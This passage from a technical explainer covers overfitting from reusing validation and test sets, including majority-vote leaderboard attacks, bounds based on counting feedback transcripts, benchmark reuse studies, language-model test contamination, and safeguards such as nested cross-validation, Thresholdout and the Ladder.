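The attack works because each random list is slightly better or worse than chance on these particular items. The average distance from 50% is 1/√(2πn), or about 1.8 points for 500 items. After step 3, every list is on the right side of 50%, so a typical list gives the correct answer to a snippet with probability 51.8%. One such list is nearly worthless, but the votes add up. With k lists, the correct answer leads by 2k/√(2πn) votes on average, while the random variation in the lead has a standard deviation of about √k. The ratio of the two is

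√(2k / πn)

The vote is right when a normal variable with this mean and a standard deviation of 1 is positive. When k = n the ratio is 0.80, which gives 79%. When k is much smaller than n, the score is approximately

½ + (1/π) √(k/n)

The excess therefore grows with √(k/n), whereas the bound for fixed candidates grows with √(ln k / n). For 500 validation items, the approximate scores are:

| Queries | Best single random list | Majority vote | Either one on new data |
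|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 79% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 94% | 50% |

If someone had fixed the vote and the 500 lists in advance, all 501 scores would almost certainly have been within 10 points of their true values, but the vote's score is 29 points too high.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. Discarding them would give about 71% with 500 queries on 500 items. They tested this version with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission's score on the 4,000 was strongly biased, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. The attacker didn't need to know which labels were scored. Rounding the scores to five decimal places made no real difference, since the attack still works when each score has an error of up to 1/√n, or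 4.5 points for 500 items. Smith and Ullman's course slides *Adaptive Data Analysis* (2025) describe a similar attack, in which 100 queries on 1,000 items produced a score about 10 points too high.

The developer can make all 500 lists before seeing any score. Only the final vote depends on the scores, and that one candidate is enough to break the bound. Acharya and Suresh (2019) proved more generally, in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, that an attacker who plans every query in advance can overfit as much as one who adapts each query to earlier answers, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound still holds for a developer who plans 100 training runs in advance and chooses the best one. It doesn't cover an ensemble that weights the runs by their validation scores, because the ensemble is a new candidate built from those scores.

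The outer loop can also recover labels one at a time. If it changes the answer to one snippet and the score rises by 0.2 points, the new answer is correct, and if the score falls, the old one was. After one query for the starting list, 500 more reveal every label. With few queries this is less efficient than voting, because 20 queries reveal about 20 labels and add about 2 points to the score, while voting adds 6. Better choices of queries can recover all n yes-or-no labels with a number of queries proportional to n/log n. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) traces this classic result to Erdős and Rényi.

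Starting with a good learner instead of random guesses doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose the learner is certain and correct about 300 of the 500 code snippets and does no better than chance on the other 200, for an accuracy of 80%. If the outer loop can identify the 200 uncertain snippets from the learner's confidence, it can vary only those answers. The vote over 200 queries would get 79% of them right, raising the validation score to about 92% while true accuracy stayed at 80%. Even 20 queries would add about 4 points. Feldman and colleagues recommend treating n as the number of items that are hard to classify, and the number of classes as the number of plausible answers to each.

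More classes make the attack harder. With m equally likely classes and relatively few queries, the largest possible excess grows as √(k/(mn)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Feldman and colleagues proved that no attack can do better, and Acharya and Suresh found one that reaches this rate. The number of queries needed for a given excess therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes. But most of this protection is lost if the learner has already narrowed each item down to two plausible answers.

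### Selecting variables on random labels

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect with a procedure that many analysts would consider careful. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 normally distributed variables, and randomly labeled each example +1 or −1. No classifier can be more than 50% accurate on such data. They used half of the examples for training and the other half as a holdout set for validation.

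The simulated analyst measured how strongly each variable correlated with the label in both sets. A variable passed if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then picked the passing variables with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier added up the chosen variables, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations, and predicted +1 if the total was positive.

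With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, and the results varied by less than half a percentage point.

The 63% accuracy follows from the selection rule. A meaningless variable's correlation with the label has a 32% chance of being at least one standard deviation from zero in each set, and when both correlations are that large, they have the same sign half the time. About 5% of the 10,000 variables, or 500, therefore pass by luck. Their average correlation in the holdout set is about 0.015, so each would predict the label correctly only 50.6% of the time. When the classifier adds 500 of them together, their small advantages sum to 7.6, compared with random variation of about 22. The total advantage is therefore about a third of a standard deviation,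 which corresponds to 63% accuracy.

The mistake is to measure the finished classifier on the same holdout set used to check each variable. The check itself looks like good practice, because it removes variables that seem useful only in the training data. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation wouldn't solve the problem if the analyst used it to check the variables, since the same examples would still serve both purposes. They designed the experiment to test a safeguard called Thresholdout, but a third set of examples, used only for the final measurement, would also have revealed the problem.

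The developer could easily make this mistake with the scanner. Suppose the scanner contains 300 rules, and the developer tests each one on the 500 verified snippets, keeps those that do better than chance, and combines them into a new labeller. Even if all the rules were worthless, the labeller would still score well above 50% on those snippets. Real rules usually have some value, so part of the score would be genuine, but the developer couldn't tell how much from the same 500 snippets.

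### Counting the possible transcripts

The proof for fixed candidates can be repaired by counting everything the outer loop might have received. Call the full sequence of responses a transcript. Once the training data and any random choices are fixed, the transcript completely determines the final model. If the outer loop receives at most B bits, there are at most 2^B transcripts, so at most 2^B final models can result. Someone could in principle list all of them before looking at a single verified label. They are then fixed candidates, and the earlier formula applies with k = 2^B:

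ε = √((B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Dwork and colleagues proved more generally that if a bad outcome has probability β for each fixed transcript, it has probability at most 2^B β for the whole search. Feldman and colleagues applied the same argument to exact accuracy scores, where k queries on n items allow at most (n + 1)^k transcripts.

For 20 queries on 500 items, with δ = 0.05, the bounds on the final model's score, including the two given earlier, are:

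| Feedback | Possible final models | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among 20 candidates fixed in advance | 20 | 8 points |
| One bit per query | 2²⁰, or about a million | 13 points |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole percentage | 101²⁰ | 31 points |
| Exact accuracy | 501²⁰ | 36 points |
| A number with six digits | 1,000,000²⁰ | 53 points |

Rounding the accuracy to a whole percentage hardly improves the bound, because 101 possible values is still a lot. Reducing each response to one bit helps much more. With the six-digit number, such as an average loss, the bound is too wide to be useful, and the earlier result on loss scores shows the risk is real. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a paper on extracting labels from competition scores, recommends judging contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

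Returning only one bit per query isn't safe if there are many queries. The majority vote needs just one bit from each list, whether it scored above or below half. With 500 such bits, the bound is 59 points, which guarantees nothing, and the vote's score is 29 points too high. For a long series of one-bit responses, the bound is roughly 0.59√(B/n), while the vote's score is too high by 0.32√(B/n) as long as B is well below n. The vote therefore reaches more than half the bound in that range, so no argument based only on the number of bits could give a much better guarantee.

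The bound improves if most responses are predictable. Nakkiran and Błasiok consider a search in which each test returns only "pass" or "fail" and the researcher stops at the first pass. The researcher chooses each new candidate knowing only that all the previous ones failed, so they could have written the whole list in advance by assuming each test would fail. The bound for 100 adaptive tests is therefore 9.1 points, the same as for 100 fixed candidates. If the search continues until the third pass, there are at most 100³ possible candidates, and the bound rises to 13.2 points.

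Bertran and colleagues use the same reasoning for a search whose only feedback is whether each model beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement. The bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. If any sequence of 50 yes-or-no responses were possible, the bound for the final model would be 6.2 points, and with 50 exact scores it would be about 21. With 500 items, the bounds for their search would be 7.5 points for the first model and 15 for the seventh.

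These calculations assume the developer has counted every route by which label information reaches the outer loop. If the developer opens the list of wrong answers even once, the outer loop can work out all 500 labels, since a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one. The bound for the remaining one-bit responses then no longer applies.

An ordinary search may use very little of the information in its feedback. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions with public leaderboards and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting.

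## Why reused test sets have misled less than the theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have scored their models on the same few public test sets for years, and each new model builds on whatever scored well before, so these test sets have in effect served as validation sets. The worst-case theory allows serious overfitting here. On 50,000 two-class items, for example, a majority vote of 5,000 random guesses would score about 10 points too high. Yet researchers who checked the old results on new data found little overfitting of this kind.

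### New test sets for two image benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They drew images from the same sources as the originals and followed the same labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then scored models from a decade of research on the old and new test sets.

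Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a drop of about one point at most, so either the models had adapted to the old images or the new images were harder.

Separating these two causes requires comparing many models. Later models, which came out of more tuning on the same test images, lost the least accuracy on the new images. If tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model with 90% accuracy on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% would get about 88%. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

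A multiplier above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model near 100% has few errors to multiply. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that helps here, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties have mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

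Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Making all the images harder by the same amount then subtracts the same number inside Φ for every classifier. The best CIFAR-10 model's drop corresponds to subtracting 0.45, and this one number predicts the others well:

| Accuracy on old images | Predicted on new images | Measured on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4 | (used to set the shift) | 95.5 |
| 95.9 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
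| 93.5 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| 88.5 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| 85.6 | 73.0 | 73.1 |

So harder images are enough to explain the CIFAR-10 results. On ImageNet, the shift is slightly larger for the best model (0.36) than for the much older AlexNet (0.31), a difference that amounts to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Overfitting could explain this difference, but so could a change in how much the images vary in difficulty.

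Small choices in collecting the images had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers which candidate images belonged to each class, and used their answers to make three versions of the new ImageNet set. With the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. With images picked about as often as the originals, it was 12 points lower. The workers' choices can't fully explain the 12-point drop, since that version should have been about as hard as the original.

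The experiment also couldn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Testing for that requires new items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions usually provide such items. The organisers randomly split the test set into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

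In most competitions, the public and private scores agreed closely. In one on speech recognition, contestants made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public items. A deliberate attack would need far fewer submissions to inflate a score, yet the public scores of the top tenth were not inflated. In another, on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth were about 1 point too high. These submissions came from many separate teams, so no single search used all the feedback.

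Some overfitting did occur. Statistically significant gaps between public and private scores appeared more often than chance alone would produce. They were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common in each team's first submission, as one would expect from adapting to the public scores. But with tens of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and these gaps were typically below 1 point.

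Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had much larger average gaps. Roelofs and colleagues report that two of them had splits that were not properly random. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other used robot sensor readings cut from continuous series. The other three competitions had test sets of 500, 418 and 300 items in total. The gaps in these five competitions shrank among the very best submissions, whereas adaptive overfitting should make them grow.

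The small competitions are weak evidence either way. The one with 500 items had 400 public and 100 private. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 items is 4 percentage points. Every submission was scored on the same 100, so averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove the error. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but note that a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

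Test labels can also leak without any scores. In a competition on cancer treatment, a team found the test labels on a public website, and the organisers released a second test set.

### Similar models and many classes

Competing models tend to get the same items wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If two models nearly always agree in this way, one can't score far above its true accuracy unless the other's score is also too high. Testing a thousand similar models is therefore less likely to produce a misleadingly high score by chance than testing a thousand different ones.

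If the models are fixed in advance, the standard bound lets a developer score 257,397 of them on ImageNet's 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. The benefit is small because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so quadrupling that number barely changes it. Similarity has a larger effect on selection bias, which fell from 4.5 points to 2.5 in the earlier example of 100 equally good candidates.

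Mania and colleagues also found that models from an automated, adaptive search were highly similar. But their guarantee for adaptive searches requires all the models the search could have proposed, had the scores been different, to be similar too, which is hard to check. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who submits random guesses, since those disagree with one another about half the time on two-class items.

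Having many classes also makes it harder to overfit to a reused test set. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took a model with about 75% accuracy and, for the images it was least sure of, guessed only among its most likely answers. Their best attack raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 queries, a third of what the majority vote would gain on the same number of two-class items. They suspect that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do this by accident.

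This can't be the whole explanation, though. Many of the Kaggle competitions had only two classes, including one on telling dogs from cats, and there was little overfitting in those either.

### Limited analysts and short descriptions

The worst-case searcher remembers every score and combines them all at the end, which real researchers usually don't do. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied searchers whose next choice depends mostly on recent results or stays close to where they started. Bertran and colleagues describe this as covering the range between a fixed list and a fully adversarial search. This assumption is plausible for a researcher who keeps adjusting last month's best model, but an automated search can easily store every score and use it later.

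Blum and Hardt proposed a related explanation, that researchers respond mainly when a model clearly beats the previous best and ignore most other scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria. A model can then be the best on some combination of criteria without being the best overall, and many more submissions therefore count as improvements. For a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria also grows in proportion to that logarithm, the required size grows much faster, with the square root of the number of submissions.

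Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. The 90th percentile of the gap between scores on the reused test set and scores on held-out data, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 4.1 points when feedback was limited to new overall records. It was 8.4 points when feedback also included task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and it remains open how often ordinary development comes close to them.

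Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, look at the finished model instead of the search. They imagine an expert referee who has been asleep since the test set was created and knows the field only up to that date, and they ask how long a message the referee would need to reconstruct the model. If the model is "a standard network with this optimiser and this learning rate", only a short message depends on the test set, even if the researcher saw thousands of scores. The bound for B bits of feedback then applies with B as the length of the message.

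Some techniques are standard today only because they did well on the test set, so the message to the sleeping referee has to spell them out, even though any current expert would take them for granted. Arora and Zhang report that their estimates are still informative in many modern settings, whereas bounds that count every accuracy score often are not. Bertran and colleagues have since tested the idea directly with AI agents.

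Short descriptions seem to be the most general of these explanations, since they don't depend on the number of classes or on how the researcher searched. But their protection depends heavily on the size of the test set. With 50,000 test items, the bound for a model that takes 100 bits to describe is 2.7 points, and with 500 items it is 27 points.

### Contamination and private testing of language models

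All four explanations assume that information about the test labels reaches the model only through scores. But the web text that language models train on may include the test items. This contamination can inflate even the first score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately put test items into the training text, and concludes that models clearly memorise and use them.

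*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some families of models lost up to about 8 points on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to lose more. This suggests contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the training data, because choosing models by their GSM8K scores would not by itself make them more familiar with the wording. But the relationship was loose, so contamination probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

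*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found much stronger evidence. It gave four base models (models before any fine-tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of the originals. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items anyway.

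The same paper repeated a test in which other researchers had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are harder to interpret because they could come from contamination, training on similar tasks, repeated selection by score, or the changes making the tasks harder.

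Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seemed to reproduce details of some hidden tests. When asked to list its instructions for writing a harmony in the style of Bach, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task mentioned none. Standard vocal ranges are common musical knowledge, so this example proves little by itself. But an automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, and that increase is harder to explain by general knowledge.

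Private testing can inflate scores without any contamination. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's organisers replied that they publish scores only for models that companies release, and that picking the version people like best produces a better model as well as a higher score.

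Both sides are partly right, because the version that wins such a comparison is usually better as well as luckier. The best of 27 equally good versions would score about 2 standard errors too high on average. Votes cast after the release are new data, so the bias shrinks as they accumulate, provided the published score includes them. Singh and colleagues also complained that a few large companies received far more data from the platform than others. Training on that data is a separate problem, because it can teach a model what Arena voters like even without repeated selection.

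### Whether the reassurance applies to 500 items

The developer's 500 verified snippets differ from these benchmarks in several ways, most of which make overfitting more likely. ImageNet's test set is 100 times as large, so its standard errors are a tenth the size. Overfitting from the same search shrinks in about the same proportion, so an unnoticeable bias of 0.3 points on ImageNet would be about 3 points on 500 items. The snippets also have only two classes, which removes the protection that Feldman and colleagues found.

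Two studies of automated tuning on smaller datasets, summarised by Schneider and colleagues, are less reassuring than the benchmarks. In the first, which covered 17 datasets, validation scores often overstated test performance when there were 1,000 examples or fewer, though longer searches didn't make this worse. In the second, which covered 64 datasets, larger validation sets reduced the bias from choosing the configuration with the best validation score, but the bias caused by adaptive search could persist, and with Bayesian optimisation it grew with the number of trials.

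One encouraging case is a Kaggle competition on CIFAR-10 images. It had only 300 public items and 9,700 private ones, and received 1,634 submissions, yet it was not among the five with large average gaps. Its average gap covers all submissions, including weak ones that nobody had tuned much, so the winner's score could have been further off.

The developer does have some advantages. All the candidates learn from the same scanner labels, so they will probably make similar errors. Contamination is also less likely if the snippets are private. If the engineers took them from public projects with published vulnerability reports, a pretrained learner may already have seen the answers.

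How the developer searches probably matters most. If a person plans a few dozen training runs and reacts only to clear differences, the search resembles those behind these benchmark results. The ranking should then be reliable for gaps of several points, even if the winning score is a few points too high. An algorithm that makes thousands of queries, or adjusts 50,000 weights by gradient, searches very differently, so the benchmark results provide almost no evidence about how far its validation score can be trusted.

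## Safeguards that limit what the feedback reveals

A developer can protect a validation score by keeping some verified items out of the search or by limiting what each query reveals to the outer loop. The first method leaves fewer verified items for the search, and the second gives the search less guidance. With only 500 snippets, the developer can't use every safeguard.

### Separate sets for guiding, choosing and measuring

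Verified items can be split into three sets: a guide set to steer the search, a selection set to pick the final learner from a shortlist, and a test set to measure that learner once. The search can't fit the selection set as it can the guide set, because it never queries the selection set. The winner's selection score is still too high because of selection bias. On 100 items, the best of five equally good finalists would score 4.7 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Only the test score avoids both problems, because the test set is used only after the final learner has been chosen.

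Dividing the items makes every score noisier. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points on 500 items, 2.3 on 300, 2.8 on 200 and 4 on 100.

When labels are few, reserving a further selection set may make the final model worse. In 2018 Lévesque tuned support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets and tried several remedies for overtuning. Schneider and colleagues report that in these experiments, reserving a further selection set made the final models less accurate on new data because it left less data for tuning.

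In held-out feedback this loss is smaller, because the selection items come out of the guide set and the learner still trains on all the scanner labels. But a selection set can't help if the developer fixed the candidates in advance, because scoring every candidate on all 500 snippets gives a less noisy comparison with the same labels. A selection set is worth having when the search can inflate some guide scores much more than others. For example, if an algorithm sets 50,000 weights by gradient, the learner with the best guide score may be the one that fitted the guide set most closely.

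### Nested cross-validation

Researchers with little data can use cross-validation to measure a model without setting aside a test set, but the estimated error is usually too low if they also use the same cross-validation to tune the model. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on random data in which the two classes did not differ, so the true error was 50%. The cross-validation error of the best settings was considerably lower. Nested cross-validation, which tunes the model in an inner loop and measures its error on data held out in an outer loop, gave almost unbiased estimates.

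*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a version with five outer parts and two inner ones. With 500 labelled examples and 100 settings to compare, it works like this:

1. Divide the examples into five parts of 100 and set one part aside.
2. Divide the other 400 into two halves. Train with each of the 100 settings on one half, score on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores.
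3. Take the settings with the best average and train with them on all 400 examples.
4. Score that model once on the 100 examples set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other four parts set aside, and average the five final scores.

The outer loop measures how well the settings chosen by the inner loop perform. Because the five rounds may choose different settings, the average describes the whole selection procedure and not any one model. To get a model to release, the researcher runs the inner search once more on all 500 examples.

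The main drawback of nesting is the computation it requires. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) calculates the number of inner training runs by multiplying the numbers of outer parts, inner parts and settings, which gives 1,000 here. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets and found that a single cross-validation usually picked an algorithm of similar quality, provided the algorithms had few hyperparameters. So nesting is mainly useful for measuring how well the chosen algorithm performs.

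With held-out feedback, nesting can take very little extra computation. Suppose the developer has trained 100 candidates on the scanner labels, with settings fixed in advance, and stored their answers to all 500 verified snippets. The developer splits the snippets into five parts of 100. For each part, the developer finds the candidate that did best on the other 400 snippets and records its accuracy on that part. Averaging the five accuracies requires no further training and gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4 for a single test set of 100.

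An adaptive search has to start again for each part, because the 400 labels influence which candidates it tries. That means five complete searches, plus a sixth for the final learner. An algorithm can start afresh each time, but a person would remember the results of earlier searches.

In simulations on random data, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found no bias in nested cross-validation at any sample size. But as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out, nesting can't correct wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample, or related items split across outer parts. If snippets from one project appear in several parts, the final scores will still be too high.

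*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that making each part a single item introduces a different bias, which nesting doesn't remove. Suppose exactly half of the 500 snippets are insecure, and one candidate calls everything secure while the other calls everything insecure. Setting aside one insecure snippet leaves 250 secure and 249 insecure, so the first candidate wins and then gets the missing snippet wrong. When a secure snippet is set aside, the second candidate wins and gets that one wrong. The procedure therefore reports 0% accuracy, although both candidates are 50% accurate. Using five parts, each with equal numbers of secure and insecure snippets, avoids this.

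### Reshuffling the splits

Most tuning software divides the labelled data once and uses the same split for every candidate, so a long search can find settings that suit that particular split. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) drew a new random split for each candidate instead.

When all settings are scored on one fixed split, similar settings have similar errors in their scores. If the validation items happen to be ones that the best settings get wrong, all the settings close to the best score badly, and the search chooses something worse. With reshuffling, each setting is scored on a new split, so some of those good settings will get items they handle better, and one of them may score highest. But comparisons are noisier because the candidates no longer face the same items. Nagler and colleagues'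 analysis suggests that reshuffling helps when the true differences between settings are small and their errors are only weakly correlated, and hurts when good settings are easy to recognise.

The experiments used ten tabular datasets, with 500 to 5,000 labelled examples for tuning and 5,000 more for measurement. When models were scored by ROC AUC, reshuffling a single split with 20% held out gave models about as good as five-fold cross-validation did, while training each candidate once instead of five times. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which already scores every candidate on every example. With log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made the final model worse.

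Schneider and colleagues reanalysed these experiments and found that reshuffling slightly raised the odds of overtuning overall. For a single split scored by ROC AUC, however, it lowered the odds by about 23% and produced better final models. It also widened the gap between validation and test scores by about 5 points, which makes the validation score even less suitable for reporting. The wider gap is to be expected, because shared errors keep selection bias down and reshuffling makes the errors less alike.

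Reshuffling, like cross-validation, would probably do little to help the developer with 500 verified snippets, because every score can already use all of them. Scoring each candidate on a different random 100 would only add noise.

### Thresholdout

The safeguards so far leave each score intact. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to change the scores themselves, so that the outer loop can reuse a holdout set many times. It needs a training set, a holdout set, a threshold such as 4 percentage points, and a budget:

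1. For each query, compute the learner's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

As long as the learner does about equally well on the training and holdout sets, the feedback to the outer loop shows only that the scores were close. The outer loop receives a number from the holdout set only when the learner has overfitted the training set, and that number includes added noise. The amount of noise is set using differential privacy, a method for ensuring that no single item can noticeably change the probability of any response, so the outer loop can't recover individual labels from the responses.

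The guarantee is that, with high probability, every response is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the number of queries that overfit the training set reaches the budget. This holds however adaptive the search is. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that overfit can grow only roughly with the square of that size.

However, the guarantee requires about 1.3 million holdout items for 50 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, while the standard bound for 50 candidates fixed in advance requires 380. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used much less noise in their own experiment with random labels and 10,000 holdout items. In that experiment, the ordinary holdout reported 63% accuracy for a classifier whose true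 accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, with reported accuracies off by up to 4 points. When 20 of the 10,000 variables did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But this evidence comes from one simulated analyst with 20 times as many verified items as the developer has.

Weak labels can also push the gap between the two scores past the threshold when the learner has not overfitted. If the scanner mislabels a fifth of its snippets, a perfect learner agrees with 80% of the training labels and 100% of the verified ones, and that 20-point gap would use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first score can come from any source, so the developer could compute it on 250 verified snippets and keep the other 250 as the holdout. But two scores on 250 items each will differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time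 by chance. Thresholdout is therefore a poor choice for a set this small.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler method, the Ladder, for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know whether they have beaten their previous best. The Ladder keeps the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by at least a minimum step, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it returns the old best score, so the contestant can't tell how far the submission fell short.

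This limits the number of informative responses. If the step is 5 points, a score can improve at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n items, the error in the best score grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, ignoring constants. But the constants matter for small sets. With 500 items and 50 submissions, the theorem's bound on the error is over 40 points even with the most favourable step.

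A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. This version accepts a new learner if the learner's lead over the current best exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. Learners A and B disagreed on 50 of the 500 snippets, which gave a standard error of 1.4 points, so B's lead of 2.8 points would count as an improvement. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it assumes the candidates were chosen without feedback and does not correct for repeated testing.

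The Ladder worked well in Blum and Hardt's experiments. They adapted the random-guessing attack to combine only the lists that had set a new record, and the resulting error was no larger than luck would produce among that many random lists. Records become rarer as the best score rises, so 500 random lists would set only about seven even without a minimum step, and a majority vote of seven lists is weak. The Ladder also did little harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the top ten changed only slightly, and the changes were not statistically significant.

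### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues reduced the Ladder's response to a single bit, which shows the outer loop whether the new model beat the best so far. The developer limits the number of queries and the number of improvements in advance, and the search ends when it reaches either limit.

The guarantee is the earlier bound based on counting transcripts. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. If the search allows T queries, the other j − 1 improvements leading to the j-th can fall at any of the remaining T − 1 positions. The number of possibilities is therefore at most

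N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With n validation items, the score at the j-th improvement is within

√(ln(2N/d) / 2n)

of the true accuracy, where d is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. To have 95% confidence in all seven improvements at once, Bertran and colleagues set d = 0.05/7. With 50 queries, the bounds in percentage points are:

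| Improvement | Possible positions (N) | 5,000 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Third | 1,176 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| Fifth | 211,876 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 14.9 |

This guarantee is useful with 5,000 items, but with 500, a learner that scores 80% at the seventh improvement could have a true accuracy anywhere from 65% to 95%. Bertran and colleagues also use a tighter formula for right-or-wrong items, which narrows the range to about 67% to 90%, still too wide to confirm most of the gains a developer would hope for.

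The developer would get a more reliable measurement by setting aside 100 snippets as an untouched test set than by running all 500 through the one-bit Ladder. For a single score on 100 new items, the same worst-case inequality gives a bound of 13.6 points, and the usual 95% interval is about 8 points either way. With a small verified set, limited feedback can slow overfitting, but the final score has to come from a separate test set.

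One-bit feedback also makes some searches harder. Bayesian optimisation needs numerical scores to fit its surrogate, and gradient methods can't use a yes-or-no response. A record score set by luck can also block better candidates. Suppose a learner with 80% true accuracy scores 84.5% on the 500 snippets. A later learner with 82% true accuracy would have about a 7% chance of beating that score if their errors were independent. Bertran and colleagues' AI agents nevertheless did about as well with one bit as with full scores.

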